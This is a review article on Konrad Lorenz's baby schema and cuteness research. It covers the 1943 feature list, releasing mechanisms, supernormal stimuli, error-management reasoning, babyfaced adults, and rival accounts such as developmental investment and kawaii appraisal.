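# Baby schema and cuteness responses to animals, cartoons and products

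## What Lorenz proposed in 1943

Baby schema (in German, *Kindchenschema*) is a set of infant-like physical features, such as a large head, a domed forehead, large low-set eyes and round cheeks, said to make a creature or object look cute and prompt people to care for it. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), proposed the idea in 1943 in a German paper on the innate forms of experience. He claimed that adults respond to these features without having learned to, and in much the same way when the features belong to a dog, a bird or a doll.

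Cuteness here means the response, not the features that cause it. Lorenz described the feeling with three German words, *niedlich*, *süß* and *herzig* (roughly pretty, sweet and cute), and linked it to an urge to look after the creature. Psychologists now call that urge caretaking motivation, and a person can feel it strongly without acting on it.

Infants depended heavily on how adults responded to them. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in their critical review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, cite an estimate that about a quarter of infants died before their first birthday through much of recorded history. They also report that more than a hundred scientific articles have been written on baby schema, and that researchers sometimes miscite the 1943 paper. The paper is in German, and only a brief summary of its argument later appeared in English, which may explain some of the confusion.

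### The seven features

Lorenz drew up his list by eye and measured nothing. In plain words, it runs:

1. a head that is thick and large for the body;
2. a braincase that dominates the face, with a bulging forehead;
3. large eyes, set below the middle of the skull;
4. short, thick limbs with big hands and feet;
5. a body that is rounded all over;
6. soft, springy skin, like that over a healthy child's layer of fat;
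7. round cheeks that stick out.

Lorenz considered the cheeks especially important and thought a child's head would lose much of its charm without them. In his ethology textbook, *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, Lorenz (1978) later argued that the fat pads in a baby's cheeks evolved as a signal to adults. Other writers had suggested that the pads help with suckling. Lorenz rejected this, arguing that the apes closest to humans suckle well without them.

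An eighth item, clumsy movement, was added to the list after 1943. The textbook's example is a child who has just learned to walk and cannot go straight towards what it wants. Lorenz thought a dachshund puppy has the same effect because it holds its course at a walk or a trot but veers off as soon as it tries to gallop.

Lorenz's list covers the whole body, including how it feels to the touch. Most later research has dropped everything below the neck. The usual modern version also adds a small nose and mouth, though Kawaguchi and Waller point out that Lorenz's list mentions neither. Popular accounts repeat the addition. Tarlach, in *Why Babies Are So Cute*, an article for the magazine *Discover*, gives Lorenz's features as "a large head, large eyes and a small nose". The addition most likely comes from the drawing Lorenz published to illustrate the idea, in which the cute animals have shorter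 muzzles and beaks. Whether a small nose makes a face cuter has to be tested by experiment, as do the effects of the seven features Lorenz named.

### Innate releasing mechanisms

The word "schema" came from Lorenz's work on animals. In the 1930s he and the Dutch zoologist Nikolaas Tinbergen developed the concept of the innate releasing mechanism, an unlearned link from a particular stimulus to a particular response. An animal with such a mechanism needs only to react to a few signs that usually go with an object, without fully recognising the object.

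Lorenz found his best example by accident. He kept tame jackdaws, a small species of crow, which flew free around his house and attacked him furiously whenever he held one of them in his hand. In 1937 he told American ornithologists in *The Companion in the Bird's World* that the birds had one day attacked him in the same way when he was carrying a wet black bathing suit. He then found that they would attack any living creature carrying something black, glistening and dangling, even another jackdaw bringing home nesting material of that description. A black camera had no effect because it was solid and did not dangle. The case is striking because jackdaws know the other members of their flock individually, yet their defence reaction did not depend on that knowledge.

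Lorenz explained why such a crude trigger is usually good enough. He compared the stimulus to a key and the animal's receptiveness to a lock. The lock should be as simple as possible, but the key must rarely occur by chance. In the wild, a black object dangling from a living creature is nearly always a jackdaw in trouble. The mechanism relies on this regularity, so it fails when someone changes the bird's surroundings, for example by carrying a black bathing suit.

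Lorenz and Tinbergen first spoke of an innate releasing "schema". Tinbergen later replaced the word with "mechanism", according to *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (Ronacher, 2019), a history of the concept's influence on insect research. In his textbook, Lorenz gave a reason for the change: "schema" suggested that the animal carries a simplified picture of the whole object, while experiments suggested that it responds to separate signs. Tinbergen had worked with nestling blackbirds, which stretch their open beaks towards the parent's head. When he showed them two touching cardboard discs at the same height, they aimed at the smaller one, and when the discs were equal in size, they aimed at the higher one. Each sign worked separately and was a relation between parts, not an absolute size, and the effects of several signs added up. Lorenz had these blackbirds in mind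 in 1943, when he suggested that similar experiments could find the ideal ratio of head to body for looking cute.

Lorenz thought that people respond to a handful of separate proportions, textures and movements, and that the response grows with the number present and the strength of each. An animal with only some of these features can therefore be cute, and a young animal with few of them may not be. The term "baby schema" keeps the older word "schema", which still misleads by suggesting that people compare what they see with an inner picture of a baby. Lorenz also noticed that German names for cute animals often end in the diminutive *-chen*, as in *Rotkehlchen* (robin).

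Lorenz's grounds for calling the human response innate were indirect. His rule of thumb was that if a crude dummy is enough to produce a response, an innate releasing mechanism is probably responsible, whereas a learned response to a complex shape requires a much more faithful copy. People coo over very simple dolls, so by this rule their response is innate. Lorenz also thought learning could make such a mechanism more selective, as Genosko (2005) notes in *Natures and Cultures of Cuteness*, an essay on cuteness in popular media. But the rule is weak evidence about human adults, who have had years to learn what babies look like. Ronacher reports that enthusiasm for releasing mechanisms in vertebrates faded after the early 1960s, probably because researchers found it so hard to tell innate behaviour from learned, a difficulty that also applies to baby schema.

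### Supernormal stimuli

If an animal responds to a relation such as "bigger than" or "darker than", an experimenter can exaggerate that relation beyond what occurs in nature. An exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus. The standard example is a brooding bird. An oystercatcher prefers an oversized, boldly marked dummy egg to its own eggs, and does not go back to brooding them while the dummy is there. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen who studied this behaviour, had a film of an oystercatcher trying to sit on a painted egg too large for it to straddle.

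Baerends also made about two hundred fake eggs and tested them on a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page about the collection, reports that the gulls paid little attention to colour or spots and ignored flat or square eggs, but tried very hard to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. Lorenz listed strong contrast as well as size among the things birds prefer in an egg, but by the museum's account these gulls responded almost entirely to size and shape. An animal can respond to exaggeration of one feature and not another, so each feature has to be tested separately.

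Lorenz described such a mechanism as open on one side, meaning that it specifies a feature as "as large as possible" or "as contrasting as possible", with no upper limit. He thought the human response to infants worked this way and that toymakers had discovered this for themselves, since most modern dolls exaggerate a baby's proportions. He recalled that in northern Germany the highest praise for a baby's looks was to say that it resembled a Käthe Kruse doll, a well-known German make.

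There may be a limit to how far baby features can be exaggerated and still seem cute. Genosko quotes Lorenz's opinion that the Kewpie doll, an American toy with a huge forehead and a tiny face, goes about as far as human perception will tolerate. Lorenz believed that more extreme proportions begin to suggest an "eerie monster" instead of a sweet baby, though he offered this as an impression, without data.

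### The drawing

Lorenz's drawing is far better known than his list. It shows eight heads in profile, in two columns. The left column shows a child, a jerboa (a small hopping desert rodent), a Pekingese dog and a robin. The right column shows a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole.

Only the top pair in Lorenz's drawing, the human one, compares a child with an adult. The jerboa, the Pekingese and the robin are all fully grown, though readers commonly take the left column for the young and the right for the adults. Lorenz wrote in the caption that people find the heads on the left lovable, and that the "related heads" on the right do not arouse the parental drive. The jerboa and the hare are only loosely related, since a hare is not a rodent, but Lorenz clearly meant to compare cute animals with less cute ones of a roughly similar kind.

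Lorenz argued that people respond to certain proportions, whatever the animal's age. A grown Pekingese gets the response because its skull happens to have the right shape, and an infant animal of the wrong shape does not get it. The drawing is commonly misread as a claim about infancy, in which young animals share these proportions and people respond to their youth.

### Two later uses of the term

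Later research has the same ambiguity. Kawaguchi and Waller distinguish two uses of "baby schema", and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

Some researchers use "baby schema" as a category, meaning infants, or pictures of infants, as opposed to adults. Brosch and colleagues, for example, reported that baby schema captures attention after showing people photographs of infant faces paired with photographs of adult faces. More often, researchers treat baby schema as a spectrum on which any face, infant or adult, can score high or low. Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants, changing the width of the face, the height of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth, to produce a "high" and a "low" version of each child.

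A difference between responses to infants and adults, found under the first use, does not show which features caused it, or whether Lorenz's features played any part, because infants and adults differ in many ways. A difference between responses to two versions of one baby is better evidence about the features, but because every face is a baby's, it cannot show how much of the response comes from seeing a baby at all. Kawaguchi and Waller connect the two uses with a proposal by the psychologists Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald, who thought that an infant's general look sets off a positive reaction and that the charm of the individual face determines how strong the reaction is. Lorenz's text and drawing fit the spectrum use better, because he graded animals by how many of the features they had and how marked these were.

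Lorenz was more cautious about other species than his followers have been. The 1943 paper describes a human response, which animals and other things can trigger. He wrote that animals probably have a similar schema for their own young, but that nobody could say so with certainty.

### Lorenz's view of the response, and his politics

Lorenz does not seem to have approved of people's tenderness towards animals. Tarlach quotes the cultural theorist Joshua Paul Dale, who calls Lorenz "a card-carrying Nazi, eugenicist" and says he regarded fondness for baby animals as the misfiring of a pure instinct to care only for one's own young. *Lorenz, Konrad Zacharias*, a biographical encyclopedia entry, supports Dale's account of his politics. It reports that Lorenz welcomed Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938, applied to join the Nazi Party that June, was accepted, and then began presenting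 papers claiming that animal behaviour had a bearing on racial degeneration in humans. In the 1943 paper, Lorenz quotes his father, a surgeon, as saying that from the standpoint of racial biology the whole art of medicine is a misfortune for humanity.

Lorenz's 1978 textbook is milder in tone than his 1943 paper. But it still includes the human response to animals and dolls in its discussion of the limitations of releasing mechanisms, a page after describing geese that roll a discarded cigarette packet into the nest as if it were an egg.

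Calling the response a misfiring assumes that it has a proper object. The target is the being that the care evolved to serve, and the cue is the feature that triggers that care. People often encounter one without the other, though a wild jackdaw almost never does. A lapdog or a doll can have the cue without being the target, so any care it receives is a false positive. A baby whose face lacks the features is a target without the cue, so withholding care from it would be a false negative. Lorenz's theory predicts both kinds of error. If people respond instead to what they know or believe about the creature in front of them, such errors should be rarer and easier to correct.

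## The view that infant features release care wherever they appear

People who coo at a puppy or a doll usually know that it is not a baby. Defenders of Lorenz's view think this knowledge makes little difference, because infant features set off the response whether they appear in a child, a dog or a toy. Borgi and Cirulli (2016), in *Pet Face*, a review of research on people and their companion animals, suggest that this may be why people feel an urge to hold and care for "anything that resembles a baby".

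Few of these defenders accept everything Lorenz believed about instinct. He pictured a drive building up inside an animal, like water in a tank, until the right stimulus opened a valve. Archer and Monton (2010), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, write that researchers discarded this theory of motivation long ago. Dale, the cultural theorist whom Tarlach interviewed, says that the response "does not operate mechanically like flushing a toilet". Archer and Monton keep the narrower claim that a simple arrangement of features attracts adults to infants, and that any other face with that arrangement has the same initial attraction.

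### From features to the wish to care

On this view, the process starts when a person's visual system picks up certain proportions, such as a high forehead above a small face, before the person has worked out what the thing is. The Oxford neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach (2016) writes in *How cute things hijack our brains and drive behaviour* that babies attract people's attention before there is time to recognise them as babies. He told Tarlach that people normally identify an object, such as a flower, before judging it, but respond emotionally to infant faces too quickly for this. His evidence comes from the timing of brain activity, but a fast response could still depend on fast recognition.

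The effects of the features add up, as Lorenz supposed, so no single feature is necessary. An animal with small eyes can still trigger the response if it has a large head and fat cheeks, and a toy can trigger it with only two features if the maker exaggerates them enough. This is how so many different things could trigger the response.

Kawaguchi and Waller point out that the features of a real face vary together, and that the look of the whole can affect cuteness in ways the separate parts do not predict. Several studies have found that eye size alone poorly predicts how cute a face looks. This counts against the idea that the effects of separate features simply add up, but not against the rest of the theory, because a whole configuration could also release a response.

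*Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that infant faces quickly capture adults' attention, make them smile and prompt them to come close and protect. In a dot-probe experiment by Brosch and colleagues, people saw an infant face and an adult face side by side, then a target on one side. They responded faster when the target was on the infant's side, though only in one half of the visual field. In other experiments, people made an extra effort to keep looking at cute babies.

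The last step is the motivation to give care. When Glocker and colleagues showed people their "high" and "low" photographs of infants, people rated the high versions as cuter and said they had a stronger wish to look after those infants. Golle and colleagues asked people whether they would rather adopt, or give a toy to, a cute infant or a less cute one. According to Luo and colleagues, people preferred the cute one whether the pictures showed white infants, African infants or puppies.

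None of these steps requires the object to be a baby. A person may know that a teddy bear is made of cloth, but that knowledge plays no part in the sequence and so cannot stop it. Similarly, in a visual illusion, one line can still look longer than another after a person has measured both and found them equal.

Kringelbach thinks that infant features release attention, liking and a wish to care, but not the whole of caregiving. *On cuteness* (2016), a review he wrote with colleagues, extends cuteness from looks to an infant's sounds and smells, and describes two stages of response. The first is fast and gives infants priority over other things. The second is slower and involves brain networks that also take part in play and empathy. Looking after a baby competently takes skills that people acquire over time, and Kringelbach says that this considered behaviour "cannot be reduced to" the rapid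 reaction.

Experience can also change the first response. Kringelbach describes a training task in which people learn infants' temperaments from their faces and voices. Babies who at first seemed less cute became cuter to people who had heard them laugh and seen them smile. A strict releaser theory would not predict this, because the babies' proportions stayed the same.

### Testing the same response on different faces

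If the features matter and the species does not, people should respond to a puppy about as strongly as to a baby. Archer and Monton asked 163 people to rate 18 photographs for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. Puppies averaged 5.66, human infants 5.64 and kittens 5.41, and the ratings for human infants did not differ significantly from those for puppies or kittens. Adult cats averaged 4.64 with infant features and 3.37 without them. The difference was much smaller for adult dogs, which averaged 5.16 with infant features and 4.91 without them.

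The researchers also measured the height of each forehead, dividing the distance from the top of the head to the eyes by the distance from the eyes to the chin. Across all 18 photographs, faces with a higher ratio tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). But the teddy bears do not fit this pattern well. The two bears chosen for their infant features both had higher ratios than either puppy, yet they averaged only 4.24. Perhaps the bears lacked some other feature that matters, or perhaps people took into account that they were looking at toys. The study used only two photographs of each kind and measured attractiveness instead of care, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

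Looking at one kind of face for a while changes how the next face looks, because it shifts a person's sense of what is average. Golle and colleagues used this effect to study cuteness in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* (2013). People rated infants as less cute after looking at cute infants, and as cuter after looking at less cute ones. Looking at cute or less cute puppies shifted ratings of human infants in the same way. This suggests that people judge the cuteness of puppies and babies by a common standard, although some of the shift might come from how people use a rating scale after seeing extreme examples.

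Neither result shows that people respond to babies and animals in the same way. Borgi and Cirulli also report a study in which human infants' faces drew more attention than the faces of dogs and cats. At least one of the early steps therefore seems to depend on species, which a pure releaser view does not predict.

### Why selection would tolerate the mistakes

Responding to puppies and dolls looks wasteful, so defenders of the view have to explain why natural selection did not narrow the response. Their best answer is that ignoring an infant in need is a much worse error than smiling at a puppy, because the infant can die, while the smile takes only a few seconds.

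A short calculation makes this more exact. Let *p* be the chance that a thing with infant features really is an infant in need. Let *B* be the gain from helping such an infant and *c* the cost of a response wasted on something else, both in the same units of reproductive success. On average, responding pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*).

A creature does better by responding whenever the chance that the thing is an infant in need is above the threshold on the right-hand side, even if most of its responses go to things that are not infants in need.

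Suppose, using invented numbers, that helping an infant gains 100 units and a wasted look loses 1. Looking is then worthwhile if the chance that the thing is an infant exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If carrying the thing home and feeding it by mistake loses 50, the threshold for that response is 50/150, or about 33%.

If 5% of the things with infant features are infants in need, someone who looks at all of them over 100 encounters gains 500 units from the five infants and loses 95 on everything else, for a net gain of 405. Looking is worthwhile overall, although it is a mistake 95 times out of 100. Someone who carries all of them home gains the same 500 but loses 4,750. Nobody needs to calculate this, because selection would favour whichever tendencies had been beneficial overall in the past. Evolutionary psychologists call this kind of reasoning "error management".

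The example also shows why checking first may not be worthwhile. Suppose a check prevents every wasted response but wrongly rejects one of the five real infants. For looking, the check saves 95 units and loses 100, so it does more harm than good. For carrying things home, the same check turns a large loss into a gain of 400. A creature designed this way would look at almost anything babyish but be choosier about responses that demand more of it.

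Lorenz had described something similar in birds. A mallard mother will defend a duckling of another species when it cries for help. But the rest of her care depends on head and back markings that only mallard ducklings have, and she may attack and kill the duckling moments after rescuing it. Defending a duckling takes effort and carries risk, so urgency probably matters here too, since a mother that stopped to check the markings first might arrive too late.

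Sheep and rats fit the calculation too. The psychologist Stephanie Preston told Tarlach that the ewes in a group typically give birth at about the same time of year and nurture only their own lambs. Milk takes a lot of energy to make and most of the lambs nearby belong to other ewes, so *c* is high and *p* is low for a ewe. Rats give birth at different times, and in the laboratory they will care for other rats' pups. Preston argues that if the broad human response had been harmful, people would have evolved a mechanism to make it more specific to kin.

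Her argument is stronger for other people's children than for dolls and cartoons. Other people's children were around throughout human evolution, so selection had plenty of time to act on how adults treated them. Dolls and cartoons, whose *p* is zero, are far too recent for that. The theory explains the response to them as it explained the cases of the jackdaws and the bathing suit, as a response suited to surroundings that have since changed.

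A large *B* also cannot be assumed for every baby, because in evolutionary terms saving one's own child is worth far more than saving a stranger's. Kawaguchi and Waller note that human infants need a great deal of care from unrelated adults as well as relatives, and think that high sensitivity to infants may have been especially useful to humans for this reason. But nobody has measured *p*, *B* or *c* for ancestral humans, so the calculation shows only that selection could have favoured a broad response.

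### Cheap and costly responses

Because the threshold rises with *c*, responses that demand little should extend beyond infants more often than those that demand a lot. People should look and coo at almost anything with infant features, but mostly reserve adoption and night feeds for infants. If people were as ready to adopt dolls as to smile at them, that would be evidence against the error-cost explanation. To test the prediction, researchers have to measure what people actually give up, because saying in an experiment that one would adopt a baby takes no more effort than saying that it is cute.

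Pets are an awkward case because people spend years of effort and money on them. Archer and Monton call nurturing reactions to pets and teddy bears "clearly non-adaptive". The pet owners in their study mostly agreed that they treated their pet like a member of the family (an average of 4.40 out of 5) and that they would offer a reward if it went missing (4.13).

Archer and Monton propose that infant features supply only the initial attraction. A bond then grows through other processes, such as talking to the animal as if it were a baby and crediting it with human qualities. By the time the care becomes expensive, the owner is attached to a particular dog. The cost calculation would then apply best to first encounters and much less to a pet someone has had for ten years.

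Data from pet owners give this view some support. Owners who were more attached to their pets gave higher ratings to faces with infant features (a correlation of 0.31), but the attachment may have come first and made such faces more appealing. Attachment was also almost unrelated to how attractive owners found human babies (0.05). If a single strong response to infant features produced both, the more attached owners should also have found babies more attractive.

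### Exaggerated baby heads

Lorenz thought that dolls with exaggerated infant features could evoke a stronger caring response than real babies, and natural selection could explain why. If a head is more likely to belong to an infant the further it departs from adult proportions, a response that simply grows with that difference would have worked well enough for ancestral humans. They never saw a head more babyish than a baby's, so there would have been no selection for an upper limit on the response.

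The classic test is Gardner and Wallach's *Shapes of Figures Identified as a Baby's Head* (1965). They showed people outlines of heads in profile, some with the differences between baby and adult exaggerated beyond those of a real baby. People judged the exaggerated heads to be more babyish than the realistic ones. A supernormal stimulus should have this effect, but a head might look more babyish without being cuter or making anyone want to care for it.

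Later studies that asked about cuteness and care disagree. Kawaguchi and Waller report that Glocker and colleagues' "high" photographs were rated higher than the unaltered photographs of the same infants on both measures. But in Endendijk and colleagues' *Mothers' neural responses to infant faces* (2018), the 33 mothers rated the high-cute and normal infants about the same for cuteness and were about equally willing to care for them. Both sets of infants scored well above the low-cute infants.

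The mothers' ratings suggest that removing infant features weakens the response more than exaggerating them strengthens it. Mothers may have differed from Glocker's participants because they had experience with babies, though Kawaguchi and Waller say nobody has yet shown that being a parent changes the response to baby schema. At least for the wish to care, the evidence that more exaggerated infant features always produce a stronger response is weak.

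### Babyfaced adults

The American psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz applied similar reasoning to human adults. Her hypothesis is that people treat adults with round faces, big eyes, small noses and narrow chins as somewhat childlike because their faces resemble those of babies. This is an example of overgeneralisation, which means giving a response suited to one class of things to others that resemble it. She explains the error by arguing that responding properly to babies matters enough to outweigh some mistaken impressions of adults.

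Unlike Lorenz, she proposes that people respond to a babyfaced adult with assumptions about character rather than an urge to give care. Luo and colleagues report that people see adults with babyish features as more lovable and warm, but also as submissive, physically weak and naive. *What's in the Chinese Babyface?* (2016), a study of this stereotype in China, cites research linking the stereotype to the results of elections, job applications and prison sentences.

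A babyish face can also affect whether strangers help. Kruger (2015), in *Non-Mammalian Infants Requiring Parental Care Elicit Greater Human Caregiving Reactions*, describes an experiment by Keating and colleagues with "lost" résumés, each carrying a photograph of the supposed applicant. People who found one were more likely to post it back if the researchers had made the face more babyish. Posting a letter takes little effort, and low-effort responses like this should, in theory, spread widely.

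The effect on impressions can be small. In *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026), about 300 people each rated either a babyfaced or a mature-faced adult. The babyfaced adult received higher ratings for warmth (4.75 against 4.33) and empathy (4.72 against 4.42). Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly, and ratings of expertise were almost the same. If people treated the babyfaced adult as childlike, they should have expected less expertise. The experiment also compared only two faces, which may have differed in other ways that affect how warm a person looks.

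Overgeneralisation may be a common feature of how people judge faces. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (2022), a review, proposes that people form impressions of strangers by misapplying social signals they know from familiar people. It cites computer models that came to encode the cues behind such impressions even though researchers had trained them only to recognise familiar faces. So a system can overgeneralise even if natural selection has not shaped it according to how harmful its errors are.

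Someone who had learned from experience that round faces and big eyes belong to harmless, dependent people would misjudge babyfaced adults in the same way as someone born with the response. Zebrowitz's hypothesis therefore supports the claim that people respond to infant features wherever they appear, but gives little support to Lorenz's claim that the response is innate.

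## Rival accounts of what cuteness is

Lorenz claimed that certain physical features make a thing cute, and that people respond to them with an urge to look after it. Rival accounts reject one or both of these claims. Some researchers think cuteness evolved mainly to make people teach, play with or talk to the young. The Japanese psychologist Hiroshi Nittono thinks cuteness depends on how a person relates to a thing as well as on its looks. Kawaguchi and Waller doubt that anyone has shown the response to be innate or common to other animals, though they offer no full theory.

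### Investment in learners

People don't rate newborns as the cutest babies, although newborns are the most helpless. This counts against the theory that cuteness evolved to protect the vulnerable. *Too Cute for Words* (Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which people found babies of 6 to 10 months cuter than babies at their most vulnerable age, and smiling babies cuter than crying ones, even though crying babies are more likely to need help.

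In *A Theory of Cuteness as Developmental Investment*, the psychologists Garsmeur and Baumard (2026) argue from this pattern that protection cannot be the main function of cuteness. They write that children seem cutest when they are sociable, curious and eager to interact, and that adults can also be cute when they are naive, enthusiastic and teachable. They propose that cuteness evolved to support "prosocial investment in the development of inexperienced individuals".

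According to their theory, people find someone cute when that person seems motivated but inexperienced, and they then want to teach, guide and play with that person. The urge to rescue belongs to other responses, such as compassion. Infant features still matter, because a person with a baby's face usually has a lot to learn, but behaviour and signs of how someone thinks matter too. A four-year-old who earnestly mispronounces the name of a dinosaur would be cute because the mistake shows both effort and inexperience, even though the child is in no danger.

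In *The Evolution of Cuteness*, a newsletter article about the theory, the psychologist Stewart-Williams (2026) finds the case for it compelling. He writes that parents do two very different things for their children, and that researchers have largely ignored the one that cuteness mainly serves. He adds that the theory is also meant to explain other things, including why people keep pets and why they want to squeeze or nibble cute things. Garsmeur and Baumard apply it to romantic attraction, to the spread of cuteness in modern societies where people have much to learn, and to women's performance of cuteness in patriarchal societies. They suggest that cuteness may even have contributed to the domestication of animals and of humans.

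Most of these explain things people already knew, and some have obvious alternatives. Cute products, for example, may have multiplied simply because they sell. A new prediction that came true would support the theory more, such as that people who find a child cute would rather teach it something than comfort it.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has accepted *A Theory of Cuteness as Developmental Investment*, and the journal normally prints commentaries by other researchers alongside its main articles. The article was still forthcoming in September, when Bownds (2026) shared its abstract in a blog post with the same title, and no commentaries seem to have appeared since.

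Defenders of Lorenz can reply that the puzzle about newborns is evidence against the claim that cuteness functions to protect infants, but not against the claim that infant features cause it. Lorenz tied the strength of the response to those features, not to helplessness. If a baby has fuller cheeks and a rounder head at six months than at birth, it should look cuter then, and researchers can check this by measuring faces.

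They can also explain why selection might have favoured a later peak. Kawaguchi and Waller start from a conflict of interest between parents and offspring. Each infant does best by getting as much care as it can, while parents do best by dividing their care among all the children they will ever have. Parents therefore have reason to look for signs that a baby will thrive, as well as that it needs help. Adults do judge cuter infants to be healthier, and they can react less favourably to infant faces that show signs of low body weight or premature birth. In the earlier calculation, *B*, the gain from helping, is smaller when a baby will probably die anyway. This reply is reasonable, but it makes cuteness partly a response to an infant's prospects, which brings Lorenz's view closer to the idea of investment.

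Cute adults are harder to explain. Overgeneralisation explains why adults with babyish faces seem cute, but not why an adult with an ordinary face seems cute after making an eager remark. Lorenz's list eventually included one kind of behaviour, clumsy movement, which is also a good sign of inexperience. His defenders could add curiosity and enthusiasm, but each such cue would make the list more like Garsmeur and Baumard's. The two accounts would then disagree mainly about whether people who find someone cute want to protect that person or teach them.

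Takamatsu, Kusumi and Nittono (2023), in *Personality descriptions influence perceived cuteness of children and nurturing motivation toward them*, report results that partly support each side. Descriptions of a child's personality affected how cute the child seemed, which a list of physical features cannot explain. But the descriptions also affected people's wish to nurture the child, which is the response Lorenz described.

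### An invitation to interact

The American psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt had already used the ratings of newborns and older babies as evidence against the parental view in 2011. According to Steinnes and colleagues, the pair argued that babies of 6 to 10 months are more sociable than newborns, and that a smiling baby is more sociable than a crying one. Sherman and Haidt concluded that cuteness draws people into social contact, such as talking and playing, and that care is only one of several results that may follow.

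Sherman and Haidt also expected people to treat cute things as having minds. Wanting company is an important motive for anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals and objects with human qualities, so a response to cuteness that makes people want company should make them anthropomorphise more. They called this effect "humanizing" and contrasted it with disgust, which they thought makes people see others as less human.

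Sherman and Haidt's account and Garsmeur and Baumard's both predict that people want to play with cute children. But for Sherman and Haidt, the child only has to seem ready to interact, whether or not it has anything to learn. On their view, a sociable old dog could be as cute as a puppy, while a theory of investment in learners should favour the puppy. In *The construct of cuteness*, a study of cute content on social media, Golonka, Jones and colleagues (2023) call the parental explanation traditional and the social one modern, and cite research supporting both.

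Steinnes and colleagues propose another social theory, that cute animals evoke *kama muta* (Sanskrit for "moved by love"), their name for the emotion people feel when a close, sharing relationship suddenly grows stronger. They tested this in two experiments with a total of 356 participants, mostly Americans and Norwegians. In the first, each person watched a short video of a very cute animal, such as a rabbit or kitten, and one of a much less cute animal, such as an anglerfish or octopus. People felt more moved and more inclined towards closeness after watching the cute animals, although average scores for bodily signs such as tears and a warm chest were low.

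The second experiment used only cute animals. Some cuddled, licked or fed each other, or had affectionate contact with a human hand, and others did something else. People rated the affectionate animals as cuter and more human. The difference in humanness was small, at 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

This shows that behaviour can make an animal seem cuter and more human, as a social account predicts, but not that cuteness leads people to see a mind in the animal. The researchers changed what the animals did, and affection may suggest a mind whether or not the animal is cute. Steinnes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the studies to decide between the parental and social accounts.

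Lorenz's defenders can reply that play and conversation are part of caring for a human baby. Steinnes and colleagues also note that infants need people to play with and talk to them as well as feed and protect them. *Kindchenschema and cuteness elicit interest in caring for and playing with young children* (2022) found that cuteness raises interest in both care and play. That result fits Sherman and Haidt's account, but also any version of Lorenz's view that counts play as care.

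A sleeping baby would be a better test, because it needs care but cannot interact. If cuteness is mainly an invitation to interact, a baby should seem less cute asleep than awake, even when its face is equally relaxed in both pictures. If infant features trigger a wish to care, sleep should make little difference. Comparing smiling and crying babies is less useful, because a smile changes the shape of the face and is itself pleasant to look at.

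The claim about minds has another explanation. If Archer and Monton are right about how bonds with pets grow, people see a mind in the animal because they have become attached to it. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to test whether people see a mind in an unfamiliar animal at first sight.

### Kawaii and the observer's relationship to a thing

Unlike "cute", its usual translation, *kawaii* first described what an observer feels and only later became an ordinary description of things. *The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues, 2012) traces it to an ancient word, *kawa-hayu-shi*, which literally means "face-flushing". It once described shame, or pity for something one cannot bear to see. Its meaning then shifted towards caring for someone and being unable to leave them alone.

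Nittono's theory also emphasises the observer. He argues that the feeling comes from how people appraise their own relationship to the thing. Infant features can encourage that appraisal, but they are not necessary. *Beyond the baby schema* (Ohashi and Nittono, 2026) reports that people also find sweets, accessories and smiles cute. Nittono describes the emotion as moderately exciting and sociable, with a strong wish to get closer, which a person can feel towards a cake without wanting to look after it.

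Wang and Seaborn (2024), in *Kawaii Computing*, reviewed 69 papers on kawaii robots, characters and interfaces, most of them with Japanese participants. The features that most often made a design kawaii included small size and round shape, which resemble infant features, and a likeness to people or animals. Colour, which is not on Lorenz's list, also mattered, as did girlishness and the drawing style of Japanese comics. One study found colourful drones more kawaii.

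People may also respond differently to characters than to babies. Ohashi and Nittono report Takamatsu's earlier finding that people with more empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in need, responded more strongly to human and animal babies but not to character goods. In a study by Kanai and Nittono, empathy predicted how cute people found babies but not stuffed toys and drawn characters. If infant features released a single response, the pattern should have been the same for all of these. But empathy also predicted how cute people found clothes and accessories, which is surprising if it matters only for things that resemble a living creature.

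If the relationship matters, a thing should look cuter when someone treats it affectionately. Ohashi and Nittono tested this with 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States. Each person saw four photographs of a model, whose face was not shown, sitting with an object. The objects were two stuffed animals, a panda and a triceratops, and two plain cylindrical pillows. The model held one stuffed animal and one pillow, and kept their hands on the table beside the other two objects. People rated how cute each object was from 1 to 7 and guessed how cute the model found it.

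The kind of object affected scores far more than touch did. Stuffed animals scored 2.82 standard deviations above pillows in Japan and 2.38 in the United States. Touched objects scored 0.11 standard deviations above untouched ones in Japan, which could easily have been chance, and 0.13 in the United States, which was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the two countries, the effect of touch was significant (*p* = 0.007).

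If ratings follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that in Japan, a randomly chosen person judging a touched object would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person judging an untouched one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For stuffed animals against pillows, the figure would be about 98%.

Ohashi and Nittono predicted that touch would matter more for the stuffed animals than for the pillows, but found no sign of this. They suggest that the effects of appearance and touch may simply add together, although the effect of touch was so small that the study had little chance of detecting such a difference. Touch had a clearer effect on people's guesses about the model's feelings. Observers apparently took holding an object as a sign of affection for it, but felt little more affection for it themselves.

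Touch may not affect cuteness specifically. Ratings of how beautiful and how infantile the objects were followed much the same pattern, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Perhaps holding an object slightly improves every impression of it, or perhaps people gave similar answers because all three questions were on one screen. Other studies have also found small or uncertain effects of touch. Okada and colleagues found that a presenter's touch raised the cuteness of a stuffed doll by 0.15 standard deviations. Shiomi and colleagues found that children, small robots and even cherries, which have no infant features, looked cuter when they faced and touched each other.

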